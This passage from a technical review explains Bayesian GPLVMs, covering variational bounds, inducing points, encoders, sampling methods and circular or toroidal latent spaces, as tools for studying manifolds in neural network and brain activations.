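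The noisy circle shows how the two terms determine the variance. Suppose the circle is known and the latent position is the angle. A variance of S in the angle then lowers the expected log-likelihood by about S/(2 × 0.1²) = 50S. The parts of the bound that contain S sum to −50S − ½S + ½ log S, which is highest at S = 1/101. This gives a standard deviation of 0.0995 radians, almost exactly the position uncertainty calculated earlier for this case.

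However, q(xₙ) is Gaussian, so it has only one peak. If the curve passes close to itself and an activation could belong to either stretch, q(xₙ) will usually concentrate on one of them, and its standard deviation will not show that the other is also plausible.

### Inducing points

The KL term is easy to compute because q and the prior are both Gaussian. The expected log-likelihood is the hard part. To make it tractable, Titsias and Lawrence added inducing points, a set of M latent inputs Z = (z₁, …, z_M) whose function values summarise the GP. Let u_d hold the values of the d-th coordinate of the mapping at these inputs, and let K_MM be the matrix of kernel values between them. Given u_d, the expected value of the mapping at a position x is

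k(x, Z) K_MM⁻¹ u_d.

Here x appears only in the kernel values k(x, Z) and no longer inside an inverse. Using a distribution φ(u_d) over the inducing values, Titsias and Lawrence obtain a second bound for each column y_d of the data:

log p(y_d|X) ≥ E_φ[log N(y_d | K_NM K_MM⁻¹ u_d, σ²I)] − KL(φ(u_d)‖p(u_d)) − (1/2σ²) Σₙ rₙ.

K_NM contains the kernel values between the N positions and the M inducing inputs. The quantity rₙ = k(xₙ, xₙ) − k(xₙ, Z)K_MM⁻¹k(Z, xₙ) is the variance that f(xₙ) would still have if we knew the inducing values. It is zero at an inducing input and grows with the distance from one. For a squared-exponential kernel with s = 1 and ℓ = 1, it is 0.03 halfway between two inducing inputs one lengthscale apart, and 0.35 if they are two lengthscales apart. The inducing inputs therefore have to be spaced about a lengthscale apart or less throughout the occupied part of the latent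 space.

Inducing inputs add no flexibility to the model. Integrating over the inducing values gives back the original likelihood wherever the inputs lie, so moving them only changes how tight the bound is. The optimiser can therefore place them without the risk of overfitting that comes with optimised latent positions. With N activations and M inducing points, they also reduce the number of operations per step from order N³ to order NM². For 10,000 activations and 100 inducing points, that is about 100 million operations instead of a trillion.

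### The psi statistics

What remains is to average the second bound over q(X). After expanding the squares, the positions appear in only three quantities, and their averages are the psi statistics:

- ψ₀ = Σₙ E_q[k(xₙ, xₙ)], the total prior variance of the mapping at the uncertain positions;
- Ψ₁, an N × M matrix with entries E_q[k(xₙ, z_m)], the average kernel value between an uncertain position and an inducing input;
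- Ψ₂, an M × M matrix with entries Σₙ E_q[k(xₙ, z_m) k(xₙ, z_m′)], which also records how much those kernel values vary as a position moves within its uncertainty.

Each entry is an integral of kernel values against a Gaussian density. The squared-exponential kernel, seen as a function of x, has the shape of a Gaussian centred on z. A product of Gaussian shapes is another Gaussian shape, and its integral is known. In one dimension, this gives

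E_q[k(x, z)] = s² √(ℓ²/(ℓ² + S)) exp(−(μ − z)² / 2(ℓ² + S)).

Uncertainty about the position thus has the same effect as increasing the kernel's lengthscale and lowering its peak. With s = ℓ = 1, the kernel value at a distance of 0.5 is 0.88 for a known position and averages 0.66 for a position with variance 1. At a distance of 3, the value rises from 0.01 to 0.07, because the uncertain position might be much closer than its mean. These averages also have closed forms for linear kernels, but for many other kernels the analyst has to estimate them by sampling.

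For a given q(X), the best φ(u_d) has a closed form too. Substituting it gives a bound for each column of the data,

F_d = ½ log|K_MM| − ½ log|K_MM + Ψ₂/σ²| − (N/2) log 2πσ² − ½ y_dᵀW y_d − (1/2σ²)[ψ₀ − tr(K_MM⁻¹Ψ₂)],

with W = I/σ² − Ψ₁(K_MM + Ψ₂/σ²)⁻¹Ψ₁ᵀ/σ⁴. The complete objective is the sum of F_d over all D columns, minus KL(q(X)‖p(X)). A gradient-based optimiser adjusts the means, variances, inducing inputs, kernel parameters and noise variance together. The largest matrix it has to invert is M × M, and the length of the activations still matters little.

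To place a new activation y*, Titsias and Lawrence keep the fitted q(X) fixed and optimise only the mean and variance of y*'s latent position. This search has local optima, so they suggest starting from the fitted positions of the activations nearest to y*. The increase in the bound when y* is added to the data gives an approximate log density for y*. If the activations lie around a circle, this density can be low in the empty centre, unlike the density from PPCA. The approximation may be too high or too low because it is the difference between two lower bounds.

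### Choosing the number of latent dimensions

The kernel in the Bayesian GPLVM has a separate lengthscale for each latent dimension:

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−½ Σⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²/ℓⱼ²).

In automatic relevance determination (ARD), each latent coordinate j has its own lengthscale ℓⱼ. When ℓⱼ is very large, coordinate j has almost no effect on the kernel or the mapping. The distribution over that coordinate can then match the prior, which makes its KL term zero.

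A coordinate is worth using only if it raises the expected log-likelihood by more than it adds to the KL penalty. If the positions as a whole match the prior and each has a standard deviation of 0.1, the penalty averages 2.3 per activation, so with 200 activations the coordinate must raise the expected log-likelihood by about 460. Optimisation therefore tends to increase the lengthscales of coordinates that would only fit noise. The analyst still sets the maximum number of dimensions, which Lalchand (2021), in the tutorial *Gaussian Process Latent Variable Models (GPLVM) with SVI*, describes as usually fixed beforehand. After the fit, the analyst counts the coordinates whose inverse lengthscales are clearly above zero.

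This count is the number of flat coordinates the mapping uses, which can exceed the intrinsic dimension. For the noisy circle, the correct count would be 2 because the mapping needs two flat coordinates to close the loop, even though the circle's intrinsic dimension is 1.

The count of latent dimensions also reflects everything else that varies in the sample. In the weekday activations that Gupta and colleagues studied, much of the scatter came from the preceding text. A GPLVM with equal noise in every direction may use latent dimensions for such variation, and long activation vectors make this more likely. Suppose an unrelated feature adds only a hundredth of the noise variance to each of the 2,304 coordinates of a Gemma 2 2B activation. The feature's variance along its own direction in activation space is then about 23 times the noise variance, which is easily enough to justify a latent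 dimension.

A dimension with a long lengthscale can still be important. If the activations move far along a nearly straight line as one coordinate changes, the best lengthscale for that coordinate can be long because the mapping hardly bends. A useful check is to measure how far the predicted activations move as each coordinate varies over its occupied range.

The approximation also affects the result. Tretiakov and colleagues fitted three versions of the Bayesian GPLVM to the oil-flow measurements that Lawrence had used, each with the same kernel and ten latent dimensions. The version with the most flexible q suppressed the uninformative dimensions most strongly.

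### Minibatches and encoders

The 2010 bound requires all the data at every step. Substituting the best φ(u_d) puts Ψ₂, a sum over every activation, inside a matrix inverse, and the bound no longer splits into one term per activation. Lalchand, Ravuri and Lawrence (2022), in *Generalised GPLVM with Stochastic Variational Inference*, identify this as the obstacle to large datasets and study a version that avoids it. This version keeps an explicit distribution q(U) over all the inducing values and adjusts it by gradient steps. The bound becomes

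Σₙ {E[log p(yₙ | f(xₙ))] − KL(q(xₙ)‖p(xₙ))} − KL(q(U)‖p(U)).

The sum over a random batch of B activations, multiplied by N/B, is an unbiased estimate of the sum over all N. Each step therefore needs only one batch, however large the dataset.

The drawbacks are that gradients are noisy and q(U) is no longer automatically optimal. For the same positions and parameters, this bound is never higher than the 2010 one. Storing q(U) also takes a lot of memory when activation vectors are long. With 64 inducing points and a full covariance for each coordinate, activations of length 2,304 require about 4.8 million covariance parameters. An analyst could avoid most of this storage by first projecting the activations onto their leading principal components, but this could discard a direction in which the manifold bends slightly.

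Even with minibatches, there is still a separate mean and variance to learn for every activation. An encoder avoids this by using one neural network to predict the mean and variance of q(xₙ) from each activation yₙ. This is called amortised inference because the computation used to train the network is spread over all activations. Like the back-constraints of the earlier GPLVM, the encoder makes each position a smooth function of its activation, so it has the same difficulty fitting a loop to one latent coordinate. The predicted mean and variance may not be the best ones for a particular activation, and this error lowers the bound.

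Tretiakov and colleagues compared the model with and without an encoder on the oil-flow data and on measurements of 48 genes in single mouse cells. On the training data, the bound was slightly lower with the encoder for both datasets (4.9 against 5.3 for oil flow, and −47.5 against −47.0 for the genes). The encoder did much better on new data, with a root mean squared error of 0.050 in reconstructing new oil-flow measurements, compared with 0.158 without it. They attribute the difference to poor local optima, since the model without an encoder has to run a new search for every new measurement.

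### A tighter bound

The inducing-point approximation has its own bias, which is a tendency to overestimate the noise variance σ² when there are too few inducing points. This happens because raising σ² shrinks the term (1/2σ²) Σₙ rₙ, which penalises variance that the inducing values leave unexplained. In a GPLVM, overestimating the noise would also widen the position uncertainty and could make a weak latent dimension look unnecessary.

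Titsias (2025), in *New Bounds for Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes*, reduces this bias. The older method assumes that once we know the inducing values, the data give no further information about the mapping. Titsias instead lets the remaining covariance shrink, using one extra parameter per data point. The best value of each parameter is 1/(1 + rₙ/σ²), and substituting it changes the penalty for each point from

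rₙ/(2σ²) to ½ log(1 + rₙ/σ²).

The logarithm is never larger than the term it replaces, so the new bound is at least as tight. With σ² = 0.01, the penalty falls from 1.5 to 0.7 when rₙ = 0.03, and from about 18 to 1.8 when rₙ = 0.35. The new bound takes the same amount of computation, and a minibatch version exists.

Titsias tested the new bound on ordinary GP regression, where the inputs are known, using three datasets of about 10,000 training points each, small enough to fit an exact GP for comparison. With 1,024 inducing points, switching from the old bound to the new one raised the average test log-likelihood on the Pol dataset from 0.821 to 0.920, compared with 1.089 for the exact GP. On Bike it rose from 2.176 to 2.326, compared with 3.105. On Elevators the old bound already nearly matched the exact GP, and the new one made no difference. Doubling the number of inducing points under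 the old bound improved the result on Pol more than switching bounds did, raising it to 0.958.

Titsias also derives the corresponding bound for the Bayesian GPLVM, assuming that the extra parameter for each activation does not depend on its latent position. The paper does not test this bound experimentally, so it is still unclear whether the tighter bound improves the estimated positions or their uncertainty.

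### Letting positions depend on the mapping

The Bayesian GPLVM of 2010 assumes that the latent positions X and the inducing values are independent under the approximate posterior. Without this assumption, one could not average over the positions first, and there would be no closed form. But errors in the positions and errors in the mapping are correlated. For example, if the fitted curve shifts slightly along the latent axis, all the positions must shift with it.

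A toy example shows how much this can understate uncertainty. Suppose that y = x + u + ε, where x is a latent position, u is an unknown shift of the mapping, and ε is noise with standard deviation 0.1. Both x and u have Gaussian priors with variance 1. Observing y determines the sum x + u fairly precisely but leaves x and u individually uncertain. The exact posterior standard deviation of x is 0.71. The best independent Gaussian approximation gives 0.10, because if x and u vary independently, a wider spread in x would produce sums that don't fit y. If q(x) may depend on u, it can be centred near y − u for each value of u, which recovers the exact answer.

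In a real fit, many activations help determine the mapping, so the understatement is usually less extreme, but the same conflict remains. The bound combines every likely position with every likely mapping, and fitting can reduce the mismatches by making either distribution too narrow. According to Tretiakov and colleagues, all earlier variational GPLVMs had this restriction, which usually results in too little mapping uncertainty.

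Their own version replaces q(xₙ) with q(xₙ|U). Each training step draws several samples of the inducing values from q(U). For each sample, the encoder takes the activation and the standard Gaussian random numbers that generated the sample, and predicts a mean and variance for the position. It uses the random numbers because they stay well spread out, while the samples of U become nearly identical late in training. The objective averages the resulting bounds. Minibatches still work because the whole dataset shares U, while each xₙ belongs to one activation.

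The experiments used the oil-flow and mouse-cell data and 15,000 images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Each model had ten latent dimensions and ran with five random seeds. One comparison model kept the independence assumption but used importance weighting, which averages several weighted samples to tighten the bound. The table shows the average negative log density that each model assigned to test vectors after encoding them. Lower values are better.

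| Dataset | Independent, no encoder | Independent, encoder | Importance-weighted, encoder | Dependent, encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil flow | 28.5 | −14.4 | −17.4 | −18.8 |
| Mouse cells | 50.4 | 38.7 | 35.6 | 33.5 |
| MNIST | not run | −334.0 | −328.9 | −348.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | not run | −454.5 | −436.8 | −481.3 |

The dependent version had the best density on all four datasets, but its reconstructions improved less. On oil flow, its test error was 0.048, compared with 0.050 for the independent encoder and 0.038 for importance weighting. Its 95% interval coverage did not improve consistently. A larger encoder cannot explain the density gains, because changing the encoder's width made little difference and even a small dependent encoder beat a large independent one.

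These results measure how well the model reconstructs test vectors that the encoder has already received as input. The inferred latent positions can't be checked, because none of the datasets has known positions to compare them with. The evidence about the mapping comes from plots along the most informative latent coordinate, where the dependent version's uncertainty rises much faster outside the region that contains data. This is the expected effect of the repair, but without the true mapping nobody can tell whether the wider uncertainty is the right size. The distributions over latent positions and inducing values are still Gaussian, with diagonal covariances for the positions and independence across output coordinates for the inducing values.

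The repair increases memory use much more than training time. In a test on oil flow with 32 samples of U, 100 training steps took 8.4 seconds instead of 5.0, but peak memory rose from 29 to 599 megabytes. The encoder's input also contains one random number for each pair of inducing point and activation coordinate, which comes to 147,456 numbers per sample with 64 inducing points and activations of length 2,304. Tretiakov and colleagues suspect that a large input already hurt their small encoder on oil flow, where the advantage of the dependent version shrank as they added inducing points.

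### Sampling the positions

Without assuming a form for q, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws a long series of joint samples of the positions, the mapping and the kernel parameters, so the samples preserve the dependence between these variables and can represent a non-Gaussian posterior. With an exact GP, each step requires the full N × N kernel matrix, which makes the method practical only for small datasets.

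Mukherjee, Claassen and Bürkner (2026), in *Hilbert space methods for approximating multi-output latent variable Gaussian processes*, make sampling cheaper by replacing the GP with a weighted sum of fixed sine waves. For a one-dimensional latent position between −L and L, each coordinate of the mapping is approximately

f(x) ≈ m + Σⱼ √g(ωⱼ) φⱼ(x) βⱼ, with φⱼ(x) = √(1/L) sin(ωⱼ(x + L)) and ωⱼ = jπ/2L.

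Here m is a constant, and the weights βⱼ have independent Gaussian priors with variance 1. The function g is the kernel's spectral density, which gives the strength of each frequency in functions drawn from the GP. A smooth kernel has almost no strength at high frequencies, so a short sum is enough. For positions spread over a range of 10 and a typical lengthscale of 1, the rule that Mukherjee and colleagues follow gives 22 waves. With two latent coordinates, a grid of products of these waves would need 22² = 484 terms.

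Tests of the sampling method used simulated data with known positions between 0 and 10. Each dataset had 20, 50 or 200 points and 5, 10 or 20 output coordinates. The models also received a noisy measurement of every position, with a noise standard deviation of 0.3. On data from a squared-exponential GP, the sampling method's average error in the estimated positions was about 11% to 18% lower than a variational GPLVM's, and its uncertainty estimates were better calibrated. The largest of these fits took about 28 minutes on average, compared with 2 minutes for the variational model. With 1,000 points, sampling took 6.6 hours.

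The comparison partly favoured the sampled model, which had priors that matched the simulation and a separate lengthscale for each output coordinate. The variational software allowed neither and used only ten inducing points. In the runs with 1,000 points, Mukherjee and colleagues gave the sampled model vaguer priors. It still had lower errors than the variational model when it used enough sine waves, and giving the variational model kernel parameters typical of the simulation did not help. Part of the variational model's problem was error in its position estimates, not just overly narrow uncertainty, since its standard deviations were larger than the sampled model's in small samples.

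In these simulations, the noisy measurements fix the direction and scale of the latent axis, which the outputs alone leave ambiguous. Mukherjee and colleagues warn that even with these measurements, incompatible priors on the lengthscale, the latent range and the measurement error can stop the sampler from converging. For character counts or years, an analyst could supply the label as the noisy measurement, although this would partly build the expected ordering into the result. For a quantity without labels, the method would need another way to fix the axis.

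## Latent spaces shaped like circles, tori and spheres

The GPLVMs described so far place latent positions in a flat space, such as a line or a plane. A line suits a character count, but it suits an angle or a time of day less well because those values return to where they started. Some GPLVMs therefore use a latent space that closes on itself.

### What a flat latent space does to a loop

A one-dimensional flat latent space has to fold or cut a loop, as the example of back-constraints showed. If a fit cuts the noisy circle at angle zero, activations just to either side of the cut sit at opposite ends of the latent interval.

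The cut distorts the uncertainty on both sides. At an end of the interval, the GP has activations on one side only. With a squared-exponential kernel, knowing the function's value one lengthscale away on both sides reduces the variance to 0.35 of its prior value, but knowing it on one side reduces the variance only to 0.63. The mapping uncertainty therefore rises at the cut, even if activations are equally dense all the way round. The position uncertainty tends to be too small there, because the single peak of q(xₙ) usually covers only one of the two ends. Another restart may put the cut elsewhere.

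With two flat coordinates, the latent positions can form a ring without a cut. But the latent space also includes the inside of the ring, where the Gaussian prior is densest, much as the PPCA density is highest in the empty centre.

Two latent coordinates with a linear mapping produce a single Gaussian, which puts probability in the empty middle of the circle. Within the circle's plane, even the best such Gaussian gives activations an average log density about 1.2 lower than the true density of the noisy circle does, or about 240 lower in total for 200 activations. A curved mapping can recover part of this difference by pushing positions from the middle outwards. A flat latent plane does have one advantage for exploration, because it doesn't assume a ring in advance as a circular latent space does, so finding a ring there is a result.

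### The circular kernel

A circular latent space gives each activation an angle θ. The kernel must treat 0 and 2π as the same position, and the usual choice is

k(θ, θ′) = exp((cos(θ − θ′) − 1)/ℓ²),

multiplied by a signal variance s² where necessary. This is the squared-exponential kernel applied to points on the unit circle. Put θ at the point (cos θ, sin θ). The squared straight-line distance between two such points is

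(cos θ − cos θ′)² + (sin θ − sin θ′)² = 2 − 2 cos(θ − θ′),

and substituting it into exp(−distance²/2ℓ²) gives the circular kernel. The squared-exponential kernel gives a valid covariance for any set of points in the plane, so it also does so for points on a circle.

*Gaussian Process on the Product of Directional Manifolds* (2023) writes the same kernel as ω² exp(λuᵀv), where u and v are unit vectors and λ = 1/ℓ². This form is based on the von Mises distribution, a bell-shaped distribution on the circle. The paper compares the kernel with a squared-exponential kernel on the raw angles, using an artificial function on the circle. The raw-angle kernel's prediction had a jump, while the circular kernel's prediction repeated every 2π.

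With ℓ = 1, the two kernels give nearly the same value for points half a radian apart. For opposite points, the circular kernel gives 0.14 and the squared-exponential kernel on the angles gives 0.01.

To see what loops this kernel favours, write Δ for θ − θ′ and κ for 1/ℓ², and expand the kernel into cosines:

exp(κ(cos Δ − 1)) = e^(−κ) [I₀(κ) + 2 Σₙ Iₙ(κ) cos nΔ], with n = 1, 2, 3, …

The Iₙ are modified Bessel functions. At Δ = 0 the terms add up to 1, so each term's value there is its share of the prior variance. With ℓ = 1, the constant term accounts for about 47% of the variance, the first harmonic for 42%, the second for 10% and the third for 1.6%.

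The constant part moves the whole loop without changing its shape. In the first harmonic, every activation coordinate is a weighted sum of cos θ and sin θ, so the loop is an ellipse in a plane. In a space of many dimensions, random weights make this ellipse nearly a circle. The second harmonic goes round twice for every turn of θ, generally in a different plane, and adding it bends the loop out of the first plane. The lengthscale therefore controls how far the loop leaves a plane:

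| Lengthscale ℓ | Constant | First harmonic | Second | Third | Higher | First harmonic's share without the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79.1% | 19.6% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 94% |
| 1 | 46.6% | 41.6% | 10.0% | 1.6% | 0.2% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 20.7% | 35.8% | 23.5% | 12.2% | 7.8% | 45% |

The noisy circle contains only the first harmonic, so a fit to it should favour a long lengthscale, with a larger s² to keep the radius at 1. At ℓ = 0.5, three harmonics, and so six dimensions, are needed to hold 90% of a typical loop's variance around its centre. These shares describe the prior, but with enough activations the fitted loop can have a different mixture, such as a strong third harmonic and no second.

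The lengthscale also determines the model's uncertainty in the gaps between data points. Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around the latent circle and the mapping is known exactly at each of them. Midway between two days, the mapping's standard deviation is 0.09 of its prior value if ℓ = 1 and 0.49 if ℓ = 0.5, although no activation lies there in either case. A narrow uncertainty band between Monday and Tuesday would therefore not be evidence against Gupta and colleagues' view that the days are seven discrete states.

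### Why distance along the circle can fail

It might seem more natural to measure the distance along the circle, taking the shorter way round, and to use exp(−distance²/2ℓ²). This function is not always a valid covariance. Take four positions a quarter turn apart and ℓ = 2. Neighbours are π/2 apart and have covariance 0.73, while opposite positions are π apart and have covariance 0.29. Now consider the combination

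f(0) − f(π/2) + f(π) − f(3π/2).

Its variance is the sum of the four variances, minus twice the covariances of the four neighbouring pairs, plus twice the covariances of the two opposite pairs. That comes to 4 − 5.88 + 1.16 = −0.71. A variance can't be negative, so no Gaussian process has these covariances. With the circular kernel and the same lengthscale, the variance is 0.20.

The problem comes from the point opposite θ, where the shorter way round switches sides and the distance abruptly stops increasing. Every position has close neighbours on both sides that are too dissimilar from one another for the covariances to be consistent. At short lengthscales the negative variances are tiny and the noise term σ²I may offset them, so a program can run without an error on some datasets and crash on others.

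According to Jensen, Kao and colleagues (2020), in *Manifold GPLVMs for discovering non-Euclidean latent structure in neural data*, squared distances along the manifold give valid squared-exponential kernels only in Euclidean latent spaces, which rules them out for tori and spheres as well as circles. They use dot products between points instead, since the exponential of a valid dot-product kernel is also valid.

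### The manifold GPLVM

*Topologically-Constrained Latent Variable Models* (2008) fitted GPLVMs with cylindrical and toroidal latent spaces to human motion, where a stride repeats while other aspects of the movement vary. In 2020, Jensen and colleagues introduced the manifold GPLVM (mGPLVM), a Bayesian GPLVM in which the analyst picks the latent space from a list. They argue that earlier periodic models were hard to extend to other shapes and lacked a tractable marginal likelihood for comparing shapes.

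Jensen and colleagues developed the model for brain recordings. Each time bin of a recording corresponds to one activation, and each neuron to one coordinate. A neuron's tuning curve, its average response at each latent position, is then one coordinate of the mapping. The model needs a prior, a kernel and an approximate posterior for each latent space.

On closed spaces, the prior is uniform, with density 1/2π on a circle and 1/(2π)² on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, where two angles specify a position. On flat spaces it remains Gaussian. The kernels all have the form s² exp(−d/2ℓ²), with d defined as follows:

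- on a circle or torus, d is the sum of 2(1 − cos Δ) over the angles;
- on a sphere, d = 2(1 − g·g′) for unit vectors g and g′;
- for rotations in three dimensions, d = 4(1 − (g·g′)²), where g and g′ are quaternions, lists of four numbers that encode rotations. The square is there because g and −g encode the same rotation.

On a torus, the kernel is a product of two circular kernels. With ℓ = 1 for both angles, about 50% of the prior variance depends on only one of the angles and 29% on both jointly. If a network added one loop for the weekday and a separate loop for the month, the activations would have no joint part, and a sum of two circular kernels would describe them more simply.

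The approximate posterior on a circle is a wrapped Gaussian. To sample from it, the program draws a number from a Gaussian with mean zero, adds the activation's mean angle, and takes the remainder after dividing by 2π. Several numbers can lead to the same angle, so the density is the sum

q(θ) = Σₖ N(θ + 2πk | μ, S).

On a torus, the Gaussian covers several angles at once. For rotations, the program draws three numbers that specify an axis and an angle, then corrects the density for how converting them to a rotation stretches volume. The method requires a Lie group, a smooth space whose elements can be combined and undone as rotations can. The ordinary sphere is not a Lie group, so Jensen and colleagues use the von Mises–Fisher distribution there. It has a single peak at a unit vector μ and a density proportional to exp(κμ·g), where κ now sets its concentration.

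As before, the KL penalty is larger for narrower distributions. A wrapped Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians has a KL divergence of 2.7 from the uniform prior, and this divergence falls to zero as the distribution spreads out evenly. It is the same wherever the Gaussian is centered on the circle, so an activation near angle zero is no longer a special case. However, a wrapped Gaussian still cannot represent two separate plausible angles, and Jensen and colleagues suggest more flexible distributions for such cases.

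*Manifold GPLVMs for discovering non-Euclidean latent structure in neural data* replaces the psi statistics with random samples of the positions. Each training step samples every position several times, computes an inducing-point bound on the likelihood for each set of samples, and averages the bounds. The paper's appendix reports a fit to 300 neurons and 1,000 time bins in about 100 seconds on one graphics card. It also describes a warm-up phase that holds the position variances fixed and drops the entropy term, because the distributions could otherwise spread over the whole circle early in training and stay uninformative.

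The uniform prior does not determine the circle's starting point or direction. To compare a fit with known angles, Jensen and colleagues therefore search for the shift and reflection that best align the two.

### Choosing a latent space by cross-validation

An analyst who doesn't know the topology can fit several latent spaces and compare how well they predict data left out of the fit. A new time bin has no latent position until the model has seen some of its data, so the comparison has to split both the time bins and the neurons:

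1. Fit the model to half of the time bins.
2. In the remaining bins, infer the latent positions from half of the neurons.
3. Predict the other half of the neurons in those bins from the inferred positions.

Jensen and colleagues score the predictions by squared error and log-likelihood. They also estimate the marginal likelihood with importance-weighted samples. On the noisy circle, the second step would use 32 of the 64 coordinates. Those 32 contain about half of the signal, so the standard deviation of the inferred angle would rise from 0.1 to about 0.14 radians.

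In the synthetic tests, each neuron had a bell-shaped tuning curve around a preferred position, with random height, width and baseline, and added Gaussian noise. A circular model fitted to 100 neurons in 100 time bins recovered both the latent angles and the tuning curves. On 10 datasets from a torus, the toroidal model predicted held-out neurons better than a flat two-dimensional GPLVM. The model for rotations likewise outperformed a flat three-dimensional one on data from rotations. Jensen and colleagues also simulated 10 datasets each from a torus, from three-dimensional rotations and from the three-dimensional surface of a four-dimensional ball, and fitted all three models to each dataset. The model with the correct space had the highest cross-validated likelihood for all 30 datasets.

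The simulations did not use the model's own kernel to generate the tuning curves, so the result does not depend on a perfect match. But the candidates in these comparisons always included the correct space, which was always closed, so the comparisons don't show how often the method would choose a circle when the correct space is an open curve.

That error is possible because changing the topology also changes the prior. If positions are spread evenly along an open curve, a Gaussian prior on a line matches them imperfectly, which lowers the bound by about 0.18 per activation. A circular model can lay the same curve along an arc and leave a gap between its ends. A gap of a tenth of the circle lowers the bound by only log(1/0.9), or about 0.11 per activation. If both models otherwise describe the activations equally well, the circle's bound would be about 700 higher for 10,000 activations, even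 though the curve is open. Giving the line a uniform prior on an interval would remove this bias. Checking the fitted angles also helps, because a large empty arc suggests that the curve may not close.

Correlated noise, such as the shift that the preceding text causes in weekday activations, is another risk. A model with a spare latent dimension could estimate the shift from half of the coordinates and use it to predict the other half. A plane or torus might then predict better than a circle, even though a circle is enough to represent the weekdays.

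Automatic relevance determination is another way to find the number of angles. Jensen and colleagues fitted a torus to their synthetic circle data, with a separate lengthscale for each angle. One lengthscale became very large, and the positions spread out almost evenly along that angle, so the torus effectively became a circle. Like an unused flat coordinate, the unused angle added no penalty to the bound. This result comes from a single example, on data with independent noise.

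### Recordings from flies and mice

The fly brain has a ring-shaped structure called the ellipsoid body, in which a bump of activity moves round as the fly turns. Jensen and colleagues used calcium recordings from 16 wedges of this ring, each containing two or three neurons, and treated each wedge as one neuron. In a comparison over several splits of the recording, the circular model had lower prediction errors and higher likelihoods than a one-dimensional flat model. Its latent angles followed the bump and were more uncertain when the neurons were less active. The flat model has to cut the circle open into a line, and as expected, its tuning curves were distorted and its uncertainty was inflated at the two ends.

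Since the ring is visible in the anatomy, the fly recordings test whether the model can recover a known answer. A recording of 29 neurons in a mouse's thalamus is a harder test, because these neurons are not visibly arranged in a ring. With 500-millisecond bins, the circular model's cross-validated log-likelihood exceeded the flat model's by an average of 127 over 10 partitions, with a standard error of 30. The inferred angle also correlated highly with the mouse's head direction, which the model was not given. The partitions all come from one session, so the standard error does not measure variation between sessions or animals.

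The mouse fit gave every neuron its own kernel parameters. A standard GPLVM shares them, and one of the reviews published with the paper (NeurIPS, 2020) asked when separate parameters would be useful. The mouse data give one example, since neurons that responded to head direction got short lengthscales and the others got long ones. For neural network activations, sharing is probably the better default. With a shared kernel and equal noise, the likelihood depends only on inner products between activations, so rotating the activation space doesn't change the fit. With separate parameters, the result would depend on the choice of axes, so projecting the activations onto principal components first could change it.

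Another model of the fly data combined a circle with a line. The circular coordinate closely matched the angle from the simpler model, while the linear coordinate rose with the average activity of all neurons. The same combination could separate weekday from context in a language model if context mostly shifts activations along one curve. Jensen and colleagues proposed future work applying mGPLVM to artificial agents, but their evidence comes from simulations and brain recordings.

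### Time and spike counts

The 2020 model treats successive time bins as independent and assumes Gaussian noise, but an animal's head turns continuously and neurons fire whole numbers of spikes. In *Beyond the Euclidean brain*, Jensen, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave the latent positions a prior that favours continuous movement over time and replaced the Gaussian noise with flexible distributions over counts. On synthetic data, these changes prevented sudden jumps in the latent path and predictions of negative spike counts. On real recordings, they reduced the same faults and improved the fit.

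The count distributions matter little for language-model activations. Entries of the residual stream are real numbers that can be positive or negative, so Gaussian noise is a reasonable starting point. The Gaussian model is weak in assuming that noise is independent across coordinates, but a count distribution would not fix that.

Whether a continuous prior is suitable depends on how the analyst collected the activations. If each weekday comes from a separate prompt, the order of the prompts is arbitrary, and a prior that ties neighbours together would add false information. Successive tokens in one text have a real order, but the activations may not change smoothly along it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count rises by the length of each token and resets at every line break. A prior for smooth movement would blur those resets unless the latent variable model allowed for them. Such a prior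 would better suit the activations that Sarfati and colleagues studied, at least while the language model's estimate of a mean drifts over hundreds of tokens.

Speed is the most directly useful improvement. The 2022 implementation fits 10,000 time bins from 100 neurons in five minutes on a single graphics card. If fitting time grew in proportion to the number of coordinates, 10,000 activations of length 2,304 would take about two hours. A shared kernel could reduce this, because all coordinates could reuse the same matrix calculations.

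### Later latent spaces

A later paper, *Bringing Motion Taxonomies to Continuous Domains* (2022), introduces a GPLVM with a hyperbolic latent space, where volume grows fast enough with distance from the centre for the branches of a tree to spread out. The model uses a known hierarchy of human movements to set the prior, and adds back-constraints that preserve distances. It outperformed its Euclidean counterpart on three such hierarchies. An analogous use in a language model would be to fit activations for concepts with a known tree structure, rather than for a repeating quantity.

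*Constructing VAE Latent Spaces with Prescribed Topology* (2026) also uses circles and tori, but with a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose mapping is a neural network rather than a GP. It gives a procedure for building latent spaces from simple factors such as circles, including spaces in which a symmetry makes several positions equivalent, while keeping the training objective in closed form. Jensen and colleagues argued in 2020 that VAEs restrict the mapping more than a GP does and offer no natural way to state a prior on its smoothness. A VAE with a circular latent space therefore avoids the cut but has no counterpart to the lengthscale ℓ, which sets in advance how far the loop is likely to bend out of a plane.

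## What the uncertainty means in a GPLVM and in PCA

An error bar on an activation manifold can describe position uncertainty, mapping uncertainty or observation noise. PCA, its probabilistic versions and the GPLVM differ in which of these they estimate. The choice of method has little effect on locating an activation when the noisy circle is complete, but a large effect when part of the circle is missing.

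### Error bars from linear methods

Plain PCA has no error bars, and the size of the discarded eigenvalues is the only hint of how noisy the activations are.

PPCA adds uncertainty about latent position, but its posterior covariance σ²(WᵀW + σ²I)⁻¹ gives every activation the same error bar. The inverse of this covariance, which appears in Lawrence's derivation, is I + WᵀW/σ², where I comes from the prior and WᵀW/σ² is the information in one activation. Because the mapping is linear, a given change in latent position changes the activation by the same amount everywhere, so every activation is equally informative about its position.

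PPCA treats W as exact, so it doesn't account for mapping uncertainty. An analyst can estimate that uncertainty with the bootstrap, which draws N activations from the sample with replacement, runs PCA on them, and repeats this several hundred times to measure how much the fitted subspace varies. Sampling error tilts each fitted direction out of the true plane by about 4.6 degrees with 200 activations from the noisy circle, and by about 0.46 degrees with 20,000. The analyst has to compare whole planes rather than single components, because the two leading eigenvalues are equal and the components can rotate within the plane between runs. The bootstrap also doesn't change the noise in each activation, so the variation of a score between runs doesn't measure its position uncertainty.

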